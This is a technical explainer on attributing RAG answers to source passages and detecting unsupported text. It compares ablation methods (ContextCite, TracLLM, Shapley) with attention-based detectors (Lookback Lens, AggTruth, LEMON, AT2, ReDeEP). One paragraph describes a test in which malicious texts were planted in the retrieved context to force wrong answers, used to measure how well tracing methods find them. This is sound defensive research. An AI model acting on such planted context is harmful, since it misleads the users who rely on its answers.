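For each passage, the attention baseline summed the attention weights from the answer to the passage's tokens, averaged over all heads and layers. It came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues concluded that attention is not consistently reliable. *Tokengeist* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for conversations between users and AI agents. Attention-based methods located the relevant text better than ContextCite with all four models, with F1 scores of 45.7 to 48.2 against 40.0 to 40.6 on one dataset. They also needed only one pass, compared with 64 for ContextCite. The two results may not conflict, because the newer test measured how well each method located the right text, not what happened when that text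 was removed.

### From passage scores to a warning

A detector has to reduce these scores to one number per sentence and compare it with a cut-off. The simplest rule flags a sentence when its largest passage score is below the cut-off, meaning that no single passage had much effect. Another uses the sum of the scores.

The largest score is easy to interpret but sensitive to noise. The more passages there are, the more likely one is to get a sizeable score by chance, so a fixed cut-off will flag fewer sentences in long contexts. The sum includes many small contributions that the largest score leaves out, but positive and negative scores cancel. If the hotel's sheet raises the logit of "Parking costs £14 daily" by 3 and an outdated leaflet lowers it by 3, the sum is zero even though the sentence depends strongly on the sheet.

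A score cut-off that suits one kind of answer may not suit another. Among the randomly chosen examples in the ContextCite paper, the top passage scored 34.3 for a sentence in a news summary, 1.82 for an answer about a musician and 0.039 for an answer about a politician. Part of the difference comes from length, because these scores are not averaged over tokens as the likelihood gap is.

The politician's case is a false alarm. Asked which party Sir Robert Askin represented, the model correctly named the Liberal Party of Australia. The article supports this answer by discussing "Askin and the Liberals" as an alternative government, yet no sentence scored above 0.04. The article may give his party in several places, or the model may already have known it, but the scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

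Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not propose a cut-off. In their verification experiment, a model judged whether the top-scoring passages supported the answer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) do propose a cut-off in *Attributing Response to Context*. Their method, ARC-JSD, removes one sentence at a time, as leave-one-out does, but measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the scorer's full next-token distributions with and without the sentence, summed over the answer. On three question-answering datasets, its top-ranked sentence matched the labelled evidence about 10.7% more often than the baselines' top-ranked sentences did. On contexts averaging 94 sentences, it needs about 95 passes, compared with 32 or 256 for the two versions of ContextCite tested. The 32-pass version took less compute but was less accurate.

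Li and colleagues suggest labelling an answer "low-evidence" when every context sentence scores below 0.02 bits (roughly the level of noise; the maximum for one token is 1 bit). They take this to mean that either the model answered from memory or the retrieved passages were irrelevant. The scores could also be low because several sentences contain the same evidence, so removing any one of them changes little.

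### The same fact in two passages

Suppose the context contains only two passages, the hotel's information sheet and its FAQ page, and both give the price of parking. The answer has a probability of 0.8 with both, 0.78 with either one alone and 0.05 with neither.

Removing the sheet lowers the log-probability by ln(0.8 / 0.78), or about 0.025, and removing the FAQ page does the same. Leave-one-out therefore gives both passages scores near zero, which sum to only 0.05. But removing both lowers the log-probability by ln(0.8 / 0.05), or about 2.77, so the answer depends heavily on having at least one of them.

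ARC-JSD would fail in the same way. If the answer is a single token with one alternative, removing one copy produces a divergence of about 0.0004 bits, far below the 0.02-bit cut-off, while removing both produces 0.48 bits.

ContextCite does better because some of its ablations remove both copies. The logit is 1.39 with both passages, 1.27 with one and −2.94 with neither. Adding the sheet therefore raises the logit by 0.12 if the FAQ page is present and by 4.21 if it is absent. An unpenalised linear fit that weights the four combinations equally gives the sheet the average of these two increases, about 2.17, and gives the FAQ page the same score. If only one passage had given the price, it would have scored 4.21, so the duplication roughly halves each score but leaves it clearly positive.

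The linear model itself is wrong here. It predicts probabilities of about 0.13, 0.56 and 0.92 for zero, one and two copies, when the true values are 0.05, 0.78 and 0.8. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected linearity to fail when many passages contain the same information, and recommend checking the fit on held-out ablations, for instance with the LDS. But the LDS would be a perfect 1 in this example, because the predictions are in the right order. Comparing the predicted logits with the actual ones would reveal the problem.

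ContextCite's advantage shrinks as more passages repeat the same fact. Suppose five passages give the price, and any one of them is enough. Each one then matters only when the other four are missing, which happens in one-sixteenth of random subsets, so its weight falls to about 0.26 and the five together score only about 1.3. A random subset omits all five with probability 1/32, so there is a 36% chance that none of 32 ablations will do so. In that case, the fit would not show that the answer depended on the documents.

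### Evidence that has to be combined

An answer can also depend on several passages together. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two texts, one stating that Alice is taller than Bob and the other that Bob is taller than Charlie. Concluding that Alice is taller than Charlie requires both. The table compares this case with that of the two copies, using invented probabilities for both.

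| | Two copies of one fact | Two facts needed together |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with both passages | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probability with one passage | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| Probability with neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Leave-one-out drop, each passage | 0.025 | 2.59 |
| Rise in log-probability from one passage alone | 2.75 | 0.18 |
| Whole-context gap | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Weight in an unpenalised linear fit, each passage | 2.17 | 2.17 |

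Leave-one-out works well when an answer needs both passages, though the two drops add up to 5.18, nearly twice the whole-context gap. Testing each passage alone works when the two passages are copies, where leave-one-out fails, but it misses passages that support the answer only in combination. The linear fit gives identical scores in the two cases, so it shows that both passages mattered but not whether either would have been enough.

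In a third pattern, common in summaries, many passages each contribute a little support. "Guests like the breakfast" might rest on twenty reviews, each raising the logit by 0.15. The sum is 3, but the largest score is only 0.15, and the LASSO penalty may push many of these small weights to zero. A detector that uses only the largest score will flag the sentence as ungrounded even though the reviews support it.

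Low scores for every passage are therefore weak evidence that the model did not use the context. Computing the whole-context gap as well is a sensible safeguard and takes one more pass. ContextCite's random ablations will almost never include an empty context, since all 98 coin tosses would have to come out as removals. If the gap is large while every passage scores low, the evidence is probably repeated or spread out, and the sentence should not be flagged for low dependence. If the gap is also small, the context as a whole made little difference.

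### How often documents repeat themselves

Repetition is probably common in RAG, because passages retrieved for the same question tend to be similar. For this reason, *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) criticizes methods that treat retrieved documents as independent.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often the facts needed to answer a question are repeated in long documents with charts and tables. For 19.5% of the questions in their main test sample, a needed fact also appeared outside the place the dataset's annotators had marked. Human reviewers found copies that this count had missed, and correcting for them raises the figure to about 30%. In a larger pool of questions, a needed fact was repeated for 54% of the questions about financial reports but only 4% of those about tutorial slides.

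They then tested four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, on questions whose evidence appeared at least twice in the input. When they masked only the marked location, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct, compared with 20% to 53% when they masked every known copy. For 41% to 56% of the correct answers, masking one location suggested that the answer did not depend on the fact, but masking every known copy showed that it did. These percentages come from only 25 to 32 answers per model, but random masks of the same size had much smaller effects.

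ContextCite split the credit among the copies roughly as calculated above. With 128 ablations, the marked passage scored about a third as much as a marked passage whose fact appeared only once, and the average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. The copies' scores added up to about the score of a single unrepeated passage, so summing the scores of passages that state the same fact would have recovered most of the missing credit.

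### Methods that share or restore the credit

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, guarantees that the scores add up to the total effect of the context. For each passage it considers every order in which the passages could enter the prompt, and averages the rise that the passage brings when its turn comes:

φ(sᵢ) = Σ over subsets S without sᵢ of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [f(S with sᵢ) − f(S)]

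f is whatever the method measures, such as the answer's logit, and the factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the passages in S come before sᵢ. For two passages, the Shapley values match the unpenalised linear fit. For five copies of the price, each copy gets about 0.84, so the total stays at 4.21 instead of shrinking to 1.3. An exact calculation for 98 passages requires measuring f on about 3 × 10²⁹ subsets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by a regression like ContextCite's but weights the subsets differently. ContextCite's choices produced larger log-probability drops, especially with few ablations.

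Xiao and colleagues' TokenShapley makes exact Shapley values practical to compute by replacing the language model with a much simpler predictor. For every token in the context, it stores a numerical representation of the words before it. To attribute a token of the answer, it looks up the stored entries whose preceding words are most similar to those before the answer token, and credits the entries that correctly predict the token. On Natural Questions, its F1 score for finding the labelled evidence was 0.417, about the same as the 0.412 for ContextCite with 256 ablations. On the news summaries, its drop was 1.01, smaller than ContextCite's 1.38.

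TokenShapley finds text in the context that would have predicted the words in the answer. It never removes anything from the language model's prompt, so it does not directly measure whether the model depended on a passage. A fact the model recalled from memory could therefore get a high score if the documents contain it in similar wording.

TracLLM divides the context into groups, keeps the highest-scoring ones, splits each in half and repeats until single passages remain. To score a group, it adds the groups to the prompt in random orders, as Shapley estimates do, but averages only that group's largest contributions, for example the top 20%. In the parking example, a copy raises the probability by 0.73 if it comes first and by 0.02 if it comes second. The Shapley average is 0.375, while TracLLM's score would be close to 0.73 for both copies.

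Wang and colleagues tested this by planting five malicious texts that could each produce a wrong answer, then measuring what share of them each method found. Across six datasets, leave-one-out found 13% to 34%, ContextCite with 500 ablations found 60% to 83%, and TracLLM found 77% to 89%. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, which had a single planted attack per context, ContextCite ranked the attack first in 90 of 91 cases. The setups differ in other ways too, but the contrast fits the expectation that redundancy makes each text harder to detect.

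Scoring each text alone was the fastest method that performed well in Wang and colleagues' test. It found 76% to 87% of the planted texts, and on one dataset it took about 4 seconds per answer, compared with 404 for TracLLM. It worked because each planted text was enough to produce the answer, so it would fail on the example about Alice and Charlie.

TracLLM suits an investigator who already knows that something in the context caused a bad answer. It seems less suited to deciding whether the context mattered at all, because it always returns a fixed number of passages. It also keeps only each passage's largest contributions, which raises the scores of passages that happened to look important in a few random orders.

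Yuan and colleagues take a more direct approach and try to remove all copies of a fact together. A model that can read page images writes down the fact in the passage under test. A text search then finds other places that might state it, and the model checks each one before masking. In the three models they compared fully, this lowered the share of correct answers that survived from 76–86% to 32–38%. Masking every copy that the annotators knew of, in blocks of the same size, lowered it to 20–24%. Copies that the search missed explain part of the remaining gap.

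Removing all copies of a fact together shows whether the answer depended on that fact, but not which copy the model used. If the sheet and the FAQ page both list £14, the model still gives that answer when either is removed, but not when both are, whichever one it originally used.

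## Measuring how much attention goes to the documents

Ablation needs extra passes of the scorer. Attention weights require much less extra computation because the model already computes them as it generates the answer, and they seem to show which earlier tokens it was using. Several detectors therefore measure how a model's attention is split between the documents and the answer so far.

### The lookback ratio

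Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, proposed a simple measure of this division, the lookback ratio. At each step, the weights that an attention head gives to all earlier tokens sum to 1. If the head gives a total weight a to the N tokens of the context, and a total weight b to the g tokens the model has already generated, then

lookback ratio = (a/N) / (a/N + b/g)

A ratio near 1 means the average context token gets far more attention than the average answer token, and a ratio near 0 means the reverse.

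The ratio compares average attention per token, so it depends on the lengths of the context and the generated text. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to 1,000 context tokens, 0.2 to 20 generated tokens, and the rest to the instructions and the question. The averages are 0.0006 and 0.01, so the ratio is 0.0006 / (0.0006 + 0.01), or about 0.057. If the context has only 100 tokens and the total weights stay the same, the ratio is 0.375.

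Averaging works well for a head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens, since its ratio is 0.5 however long the context and answer are, but less well for a head that picks out a few relevant tokens. A head that puts 0.6 of its weight on the price of parking might do so whether the hotel's information sheet fills one page or ten, but its ratio falls as the sheet gets longer. The ratio also rises as the answer grows. With 1,000 context tokens and the same total weights, it is 0.057 after 20 generated tokens and 0.375 after 200. A single cut-off would therefore treat long documents differently from short ones, and the beginning of an answer differently from the end.

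### From ratios to a detector

Lookback Lens, the detector that Chuang and colleagues built on this measure, combines the ratios of all heads and learns how to weight them:

1. For each token of the answer, compute the lookback ratio of every head in every layer. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, their main model, has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives 1,024 ratios.
2. Average each head's ratio over the span of text in question.
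3. Feed the 1,024 averages r₁, r₂ and so on to a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the span is supported as σ(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Lookback Lens learns the weights w and the constant b from spans labelled as supported or unsupported. It therefore estimates support directly, whereas the likelihood gap and ContextCite measure dependence on the documents, from which the user has to infer support. Lookback Lens can also use any attention pattern that goes with supported text, even one that doesn't reflect this dependence.

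The training data came from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which summarised 1,000 news articles and answered 2,655 questions from Natural Questions. Each question came with three documents, and only the middle one contained the answer. GPT-4o then marked unsupported passages using only the source document, so the labels show whether the text is supported, not whether it is true. It found no unsupported passages in 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 68 of 70 summaries and 47 of 50 answers.

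Chuang and colleagues tested the detector in two ways. In the easier test, it received whole spans that GPT-4o had marked as unsupported, along with supported spans. In the harder test, it received every eight-token window, and a window counted as unsupported if it overlapped any part of a marked span. The harder test is closer to real use, because nobody has marked the spans of a new answer in advance.

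They compared Lookback Lens with a classifier trained on the model's hidden states (the residual stream after a given layer) and with two verifiers that read the document and the text. The first verifier was trained on the same data as Lookback Lens, and the second on about 731,000 labelled examples from elsewhere. The table gives the AUC for detectors trained on one task and tested on the other. The second verifier was trained on neither task, so its figures are its results on summaries and on questions.

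| Detector | Marked spans, questions to summaries | Marked spans, summaries to questions | Windows, questions to summaries | Windows, summaries to questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.853 | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.660 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 0.836 | 0.847 | 0.577 | 0.588 |
| Verifier, same training data | 0.551 | 0.710 | 0.530 | 0.649 |
| Verifier, 731,000 examples | 0.766 | 0.586 | 0.571 | 0.618 |

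Lookback Lens and the hidden-state classifier did about equally well on marked spans. Lookback Lens did clearly better on windows, but its AUC of 0.66 is still weak, because in about one in three pairs of a supported and an unsupported window, it ranks the supported one as more suspicious.

One obvious cause of the large drop from marked spans to windows is that a window can mix supported and unsupported words. The marked spans may also have been unusually easy to classify. GPT-4o marked exact phrases and names, which tend to be short, while the supported spans were whole responses or everything before the first error or after the last one. The lookback ratio varies with position in the answer, so a classifier could learn to separate the two groups partly by their position and length.

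Results within a single task are much better but less informative. On windows from held-out questions, the hidden-state classifier had an AUC of 0.973 and Lookback Lens had 0.871. When both were applied to summaries, their AUCs fell to 0.577 and 0.661. Chuang and colleagues conclude that the hidden-state classifier overfits its training task.

### Heads that count the other way

Many of the learned weights in Lookback Lens are negative. When an attention head has a negative weight, more attention to the context makes the score more suspicious. A suspicious score therefore does not necessarily mean that the model paid little attention to the documents.

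Suppose a detector computes σ(8r₁ − 5r₂ − 1) from the ratios r₁ and r₂ of two attention heads. It assigns a span with ratios of 0.5 and 0.2 a 0.88 probability of being supported, but a span with ratios of 0.2 and 0.5 only 0.13. The average ratio is 0.35 in both cases, so the total amount of attention to the context would not distinguish the two spans.

The heads with negative weights contribute to the detector's accuracy. When Chuang and colleagues retrained the detector on only the 100 heads with the largest weights of either sign, its AUC when trained on questions and tested on summaries was 0.828, close to the 0.853 for all heads. With only the 100 most positive heads it was 0.754, and with the 100 most negative it was 0.744. They suggest that the positive heads retrieve information from the context, while the negative heads keep the answer consistent with what the model has already written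 and so should attend to the answer. In one example, the model added the unsupported words "and in Germany in the 14th century" to an answer. Over those words, the ratios of the top positive heads fell and those of the top negative heads rose slightly.

That explanation is plausible but unproven. A regression on 1,024 overlapping measurements can give a head a negative weight because doing so cancels noise the head shares with another, even if the head, considered alone, attends more to the context in supported text.

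### Which part of the prompt counts as context

In *AggTruth*, Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) object that Lookback Lens counts attention to the whole prompt, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the question. The ratio can therefore change even when the documents and the attention they receive stay the same. For example, the head that gives 0.6 of its weight to 100 document tokens, 0.2 to 20 generated tokens and 0.2 to the rest of the prompt has a whole-prompt ratio of 0.35 if the rest of the prompt has 50 tokens. If an operator expands the instructions so that the rest has 900 tokens, the ratio falls to 0.07.

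The simplest version of AggTruth sums each head's weights on the document tokens only, which gives 0.6 in both cases. This sum tends to shrink as the answer gets longer and attention spreads over more tokens, so Matys and colleagues suggest also giving the classifier the documents' share of the total input length. Other versions measure how evenly a head spreads its attention over the documents, or how similar the heads in a layer are. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) also leaves out the instructions and question, but by computing a separate lookback ratio for each retrieved chunk.

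Matys and colleagues retrained Lookback Lens on Llama-2-7B with their own prompt and tested it on eight-token windows. After training on news summaries, it had an AUC of 0.52 on each of two sets of questions, barely better than guessing and well below the 0.66 in the original paper. The AggTruth sum scored 0.72 and 0.66 on the same sets. When the methods were trained on questions and tested on summaries, the gap was small, with Lookback Lens scoring 0.64 and 0.68 and the AggTruth sum 0.67 and 0.71.

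The failure may come from counting the whole prompt, but the test does not isolate that cause, because AggTruth also differs from Lookback Lens in summing attention rather than averaging it. The result does show that a detector trained on one prompt and task can fail on another, even when the model stays the same.

Matys and colleagues also compared each head's average attention to the documents in supported and unsupported text. For most of their datasets and models, the documents received more attention when the text was supported, and in some datasets this was true of almost every head. This supports the suspicion that some of the negative weights in Lookback Lens come from the regression and not from heads that attend more to the documents when the text is unsupported. It also suggests that attention to the documents is a broad but modest signal of support.

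### Finding the unsupported words

RAGTruth's annotators marked the exact stretches of unsupported text, which allows a stricter test. In *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, Ogasa and Arase (2025) measured how well detectors picked out the unsupported tokens. They used the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that are unsupported) with recall (the share of unsupported tokens that are flagged). The attention weights came from running Llama-3-8B on the answers.

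| Detector | Questions | Business descriptions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, eight-token windows | 0.205 | 0.006 | 0 |
| Multi-view attention features | 0.563 | 0.553 | 0.427 |
| Llama-3-8B fine-tuned to find the spans | 0.597 | 0.504 | 0.416 |

Lookback Lens came last on all three tasks and detected no unsupported tokens in summaries. According to Ogasa and Arase, it had overfitted to the majority class and labelled nearly every token as supported. Only 3% to 5% of the test tokens were unsupported. With so few examples, a logistic regression almost never gives a token a probability of being unsupported above 0.5, the usual cut-off for flagging it.

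Even with an F1 of zero, the scores might therefore still rank unsupported tokens as more suspicious than supported ones. A lower cut-off, or extra weight on the rare class during training, could then detect some of them. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reported an AUC of 0.838 for Lookback Lens on answers from open models, and 0.866 when combined with the paper's own features. The attention weights came from Qwen3-14B, which had not written the answers, so a model can provide a useful signal about another model's text. Chuang and colleagues had avoided such a setup because they expected attention to be more informative when it came from the model that wrote the text.

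For each answer token, the multi-view method measures how much attention the token receives from later answer tokens, how evenly that attention is spread, and how evenly the token spreads its own attention. Ogasa and Arase point out that these features come only from attention within the answer. The method still beat Lookback Lens, and adding the lookback ratios did not improve it, so an attention-based detector can find unsupported text without measuring dependence on the documents.

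How well it did depended on the type of error. On questions, it caught 74% of the tokens in obvious baseless additions but only 4% of those in obvious contradictions. On news summaries, the figures were 47% and 16%. Probability-based scores similarly tend to catch invented content and miss misread content. On business descriptions, however, it caught more of the tokens in obvious contradictions (65%) than in obvious baseless additions (51%).

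### Moving a detector to another model

Collecting labelled answers to train a detector for every new model is expensive. Chuang and colleagues tried to reuse their LLaMA-2-7B-Chat detector on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, which has 1,600 heads to the smaller model's 1,024. They ran both models on the same text and fitted a linear regression to predict the small model's ratios from the large model's. They could then apply the old detector to the converted ratios without new labels. On marked spans from the question-answering task, its AUC was 0.806, compared with 0.933 for a detector trained on the 13B model itself. When the task changed as well, the AUC was 0.735 or 0.782, depending on the direction of the change.

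These two models belong to one family. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) shows why transfer between families is harder. In one RAGTruth example, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both wrote that a restaurant was open from Monday to Sunday, although its data listed it as closed on Mondays. The two models have the same number of layers and heads, so Bar-Shalom and colleagues could compare their lookback ratios at the word "Sunday" head by head. The correlation between the two models' ratios was 0.04, and it never exceeded 0.19 across 104 unsupported words that both models produced.

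This is partly because the heads in a layer have no natural order. Swapping two heads along with their connections would leave the function the model computes unchanged. A weight learned for "layer 30, head 13" in one model therefore gives no information about the head with that number in another.

LEMON is a neural network designed so that reordering the heads within a layer does not change its output. It reads the attention weights, together with the probability the model gave each token it wrote. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it on answers from five models and tested it on a sixth, for each of six models in turn. The average AUC on RAGTruth was:

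| Detector | AUC on a model absent from training |
|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.515 |
| Lookback Lens, after matching up the heads | 0.571 |
| Token probabilities alone | 0.598 |
| LEMON without token probabilities | 0.656 |
| LEMON | 0.694 |

Without any matching of heads, Lookback Lens performed close to chance on an unfamiliar model. LEMON did much better, though its AUC of 0.694 would still mean many false alarms. It also averaged an AUC of 0.677 on two sets of questions that models answered entirely from memory, without documents. It cannot have been detecting reliance on documents there, so it has probably learned a more general pattern in attention that appears when a model makes things up.

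Reading the attention weights also takes extra computation, because fast implementations such as FlashAttention never store the full set. A monitor has to use a slower implementation or recompute the weights. LEMON's total overhead on Llama-2-13B was 6% to 8% of generation time. Users of closed models generally can't see the weights and need to run the answer through a second model.

### Attention is weak evidence of use

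These detectors estimate whether the documents support an answer. There are several reasons to doubt that attention also reliably shows whether the answer depends on them.

Many heads give most of their weight to a few tokens with little meaning, above all the marker that opens the text. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. A head's weights must sum to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no earlier token is useful. The head's output is the sum of the earlier tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, and sinks often have very short value vectors. For example, if a head gives 0.7 of its weight to the opening marker, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.1 to "£14", whose value vector has length 5, the marker adds a vector of length 0.07 to the output and "£14" adds one of length 0.5. The marker therefore has about a seventh of the effect of "£14", despite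 getting seven times the attention.

Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, found that the strongest attention sink is almost always in the prompt. A lookback ratio that covers the whole prompt counts the weight on that sink as attention to the context, but the researchers interpret sinks in the prompt as a sign that attention has collapsed onto a few tokens, not that the model is using the context. Sinks in the answer draw attention away from the prompt and lower the lookback ratio, and Binkowski and colleagues associate these sinks with hallucinated outputs. Most of their seven datasets supply no documents, so their evidence about RAG is indirect.

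An obvious correction is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales. When Ogasa and Arase tried a version of this, the F1 score rose from 0.427 to 0.445 on summaries, but it fell slightly on questions and barely changed on business descriptions.

Another problem is that a model computes its attention weights before it chooses the next token, so the weights at that step are the same whichever token it picks. After "Parking costs", the hotel's assistant might choose "£14" or "£20", and the lookback ratios at that step would be identical even though the sheet supports only "£14". The choice affects attention only from the next step on, so Matys and colleagues describe each token by the weights from the step after it. Averaging over a span also helps, but a single wrong number in an otherwise correct sentence may have little effect on the average.

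A model can also attend to the right information and still make little use of it. *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines wrong answers that a model gave despite having the document in its prompt. In 43% of them, the correct first token was the model's second to fourth most probable choice, and in 66% it was among the top ten. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model had recognised the relevant information but not given it enough priority. The ranking is only indirect evidence of this, because the token might have ranked highly from the model's memory. But the detector ReDeEP rests on a similar finding, that later layers can lose information that attention heads had picked up.

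That analysis led Huang and colleagues to look for signs of document use in the attention weights. They collected cases in which adding the document changed a model's answer from wrong to right. A simple classifier using only attention could distinguish the context tokens that matched the answer from other context tokens, with an average AUC above 0.99. So attention locates the evidence very well when the model uses it.

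A sentence can also depend on the documents without much direct attention to them. After writing "Parking costs £14 daily", a model can write "Two days come to £28" by attending to the "£14" in its own answer. The lookback ratio may then be low and produce the same false alarm as the likelihood gap.

### Training attention to predict ablations

If only some heads reflect dependence, ablation can identify them. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method based on this idea. AT2 learns one weight per head, as Lookback Lens does, but from the measured effects of removing text rather than from labels of support. This makes it a context attribution method in the strict sense.

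The score of a passage s is

score(s) = Σ θₕ × Aₕ(s)

where the sum runs over all heads, Aₕ(s) is the total attention that head h gives to the passage, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θₕ is the learned weight of that head. To train it, AT2 removes random halves of the context, as ContextCite does, and records the logit of the answer's probability each time. It then adjusts the head weights until the summed scores of the remaining passages correlate as closely as possible with those logits. It removes a passage by blocking all attention to it, which leaves the other tokens in their original positions and so avoids one of the side effects of deleting text.

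Training used 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or about 64,000 passes of the model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of one pass, even if the attention weights have to be recomputed. Including training, this method takes less computation than running ContextCite at 32 ablations per sentence once about 2,000 sentences have been scored.

On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 predicted the effects of ablation about as well as ContextCite's approach did when it used many ablations per answer. AT2 worked nearly as well after training on general instructions as after training on the task itself. A plain average of attention over all heads did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, that model read a football report and answered that a kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards. Some heads attended to the field-goal distances and others to unrelated text. AT2 gave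 high scores to the relevant tokens, while the plain average gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary one.

This is good evidence that attention contains information about dependence, and that averaging over all heads can obscure it. A follow-up, *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), applies the same idea to image regions. It trains only on cases where the model's final answer was correct, which may limit its value for examining wrong answers.

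AT2 has a less obvious weakness as a detector of unsupported sentences. Its training rewards correlation within each example, which stays the same if every score in the example is multiplied by the same positive number. The training therefore teaches AT2 which passages mattered more than others, but not how much the context mattered overall. An answer that came mostly from memory could get scores as large as one that came from the documents. The totals may still differ, since the same head weights apply to every example and the model attends to the context more for some answers than for others. Anyone who wants to treat a low total as a warning would first have to check it against a direct measurement, such as the likelihood gap.

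## Weighing document use against memory use inside the model

A low dependence score can be harmless. "Two days come to £28" scores low because the hotel's assistant can work it out from its own earlier words. Some detectors therefore also estimate how much the model drew on parametric memory, and treat low document use as most suspicious when the model seems to have relied on memory instead. In the simplest version, the suspicion score is memory use minus document use. The table applies this score to five sentences, using invented values that assume both measurements are perfect.

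| Sentence | Document use | Memory use | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Parking costs £14 daily" (read from the sheet) | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| "Breakfast starts at 7 on Saturday" (misread) | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| "Two days come to £28" (worked out from the answer so far) | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| "The hotel has a rooftop pool" (invented) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| "The Louvre holds the *Mona Lisa*" (recalled, but on the sheet) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

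The sentence about two days looks almost as suspicious as the one about the rooftop pool when judged by document use alone. Adding the memory estimate separates them, but the Louvre sentence still causes a false alarm and the misread breakfast time still goes unnoticed. Even perfect measurements would therefore correct only some of the mistakes, and current measurements are indirect.

### ReDeEP's two scores

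Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, measure document use through attention heads and memory use through feed-forward layers. Their external context score takes three steps for each head and each answer token:

1. Find the 10% of document tokens that get the most attention from the head.
2. Average the final-layer states of those tokens (the residual stream after the last layer).
3. Compute the cosine similarity between this average and the final-layer state of the answer token. The similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

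The first step only ranks the document tokens, so the score does not reflect how much attention the documents got overall. A head that gives them 2% of its attention can score as high as one that gives them 60%. The last step makes the score partly measure how closely the answer resembles the documents. When the assistant writes "*Mona Lisa*", a head that attends to the same words on the sheet may score high even though the model would have written them anyway. This could prevent a false alarm, but the high score would then reflect resemblance rather than dependence on the documents.

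Sun and colleagues compute the parametric knowledge score separately for each layer. They apply the logit lens just before and just after the layer's feed-forward step and take the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two resulting next-token distributions. A large divergence means the feed-forward step changed the prediction a lot, which they interpret as stored knowledge entering the residual stream.

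They average both scores over the answer and combine them:

suspicion = α × (sum of knowledge scores over selected layers) − β × (sum of context scores over selected heads)

The selected heads are "copying heads", whose weights tend to raise the probability of whatever token they attend to. The selected layers are those whose knowledge scores correlate most strongly with hallucination.

A faster version takes each chunk of the answer, finds the document chunk that gets the most attention from a head, and compares the two using a separate text-embedding model. This brings the context score even closer to checking whether the document supports the answer, because it compares the texts themselves and uses attention only to choose which chunks to compare.

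### What the heads and layers do in unsupported answers

Sun and colleagues tested these ideas on answers that Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote for RAGTruth. Of the model's 1,024 heads, 1,006 had a higher average context score on supported answers than on answers with unsupported content. This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because every head's score compares the same answer states with a selection from the same document states, so the scores are unlikely to be independent. Heads that copied more strongly tended to show larger differences (correlation 0.41). In the later layers, knowledge scores were higher for the unsupported answers.

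Two interventions tested for causal effects while the model scored supported answers. One replaced the attention scores of the 32 strongest copying heads with random noise, and the other multiplied the output of five feed-forward layers by ten. The controls applied the same changes to nearby heads in the same layers and to feed-forward steps in neighbouring layers. Both interventions lowered the probability of the supported answers significantly more than the controls did.

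Supported answers therefore rely on the copying heads and are sensitive to those feed-forward layers. But the experiment did not check whether the disturbed model would write unsupported text, so it is only indirect evidence of what causes such text. The correction method AARF is a more direct test. It strengthens the heads and weakens the layers when the suspicion score is high, and its answers scored somewhat higher for truthfulness when graded by GPT-4o.

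Low context scores could mean that the heads attended to the wrong part of the documents, or that they attended to the right part and the model then lost the information. To find out which, Sun and colleagues took the document span that got the most attention while the model wrote an unsupported passage, and used GPT-4o to check whether that span could show the conflict in the answer. It could in 77.5% of cases, so they concluded that the information is mostly lost later, perhaps because other heads suppress what the copying heads retrieve.

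This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that the correct token often ranks just below the one the model generated. It applies most clearly to contradictions, such as the wrong breakfast time. When the model invents a detail, such as the rooftop pool, the retrieved text contains no correct passage for the heads to attend to.

### ReDeEP as a detector

The published AUCs are for whole answers, not sentences. The second test set, Dolly, contains summaries, extracted information and answers to questions about an accurate supplied text. The table gives the chunk version's results for each score alone and for both combined.

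| Answers | Context score alone | Knowledge score alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | 0.710 | 0.618 | 0.746 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | 0.723 | 0.661 | 0.824 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-3-8B | 0.692 | 0.608 | 0.729 |
| Dolly, Llama-2-7B | 0.755 | 0.638 | 0.795 |
| Dolly, Llama-2-13B | 0.738 | 0.679 | 0.842 |
| Dolly, Llama-3-8B | 0.617 | 0.733 | 0.735 |

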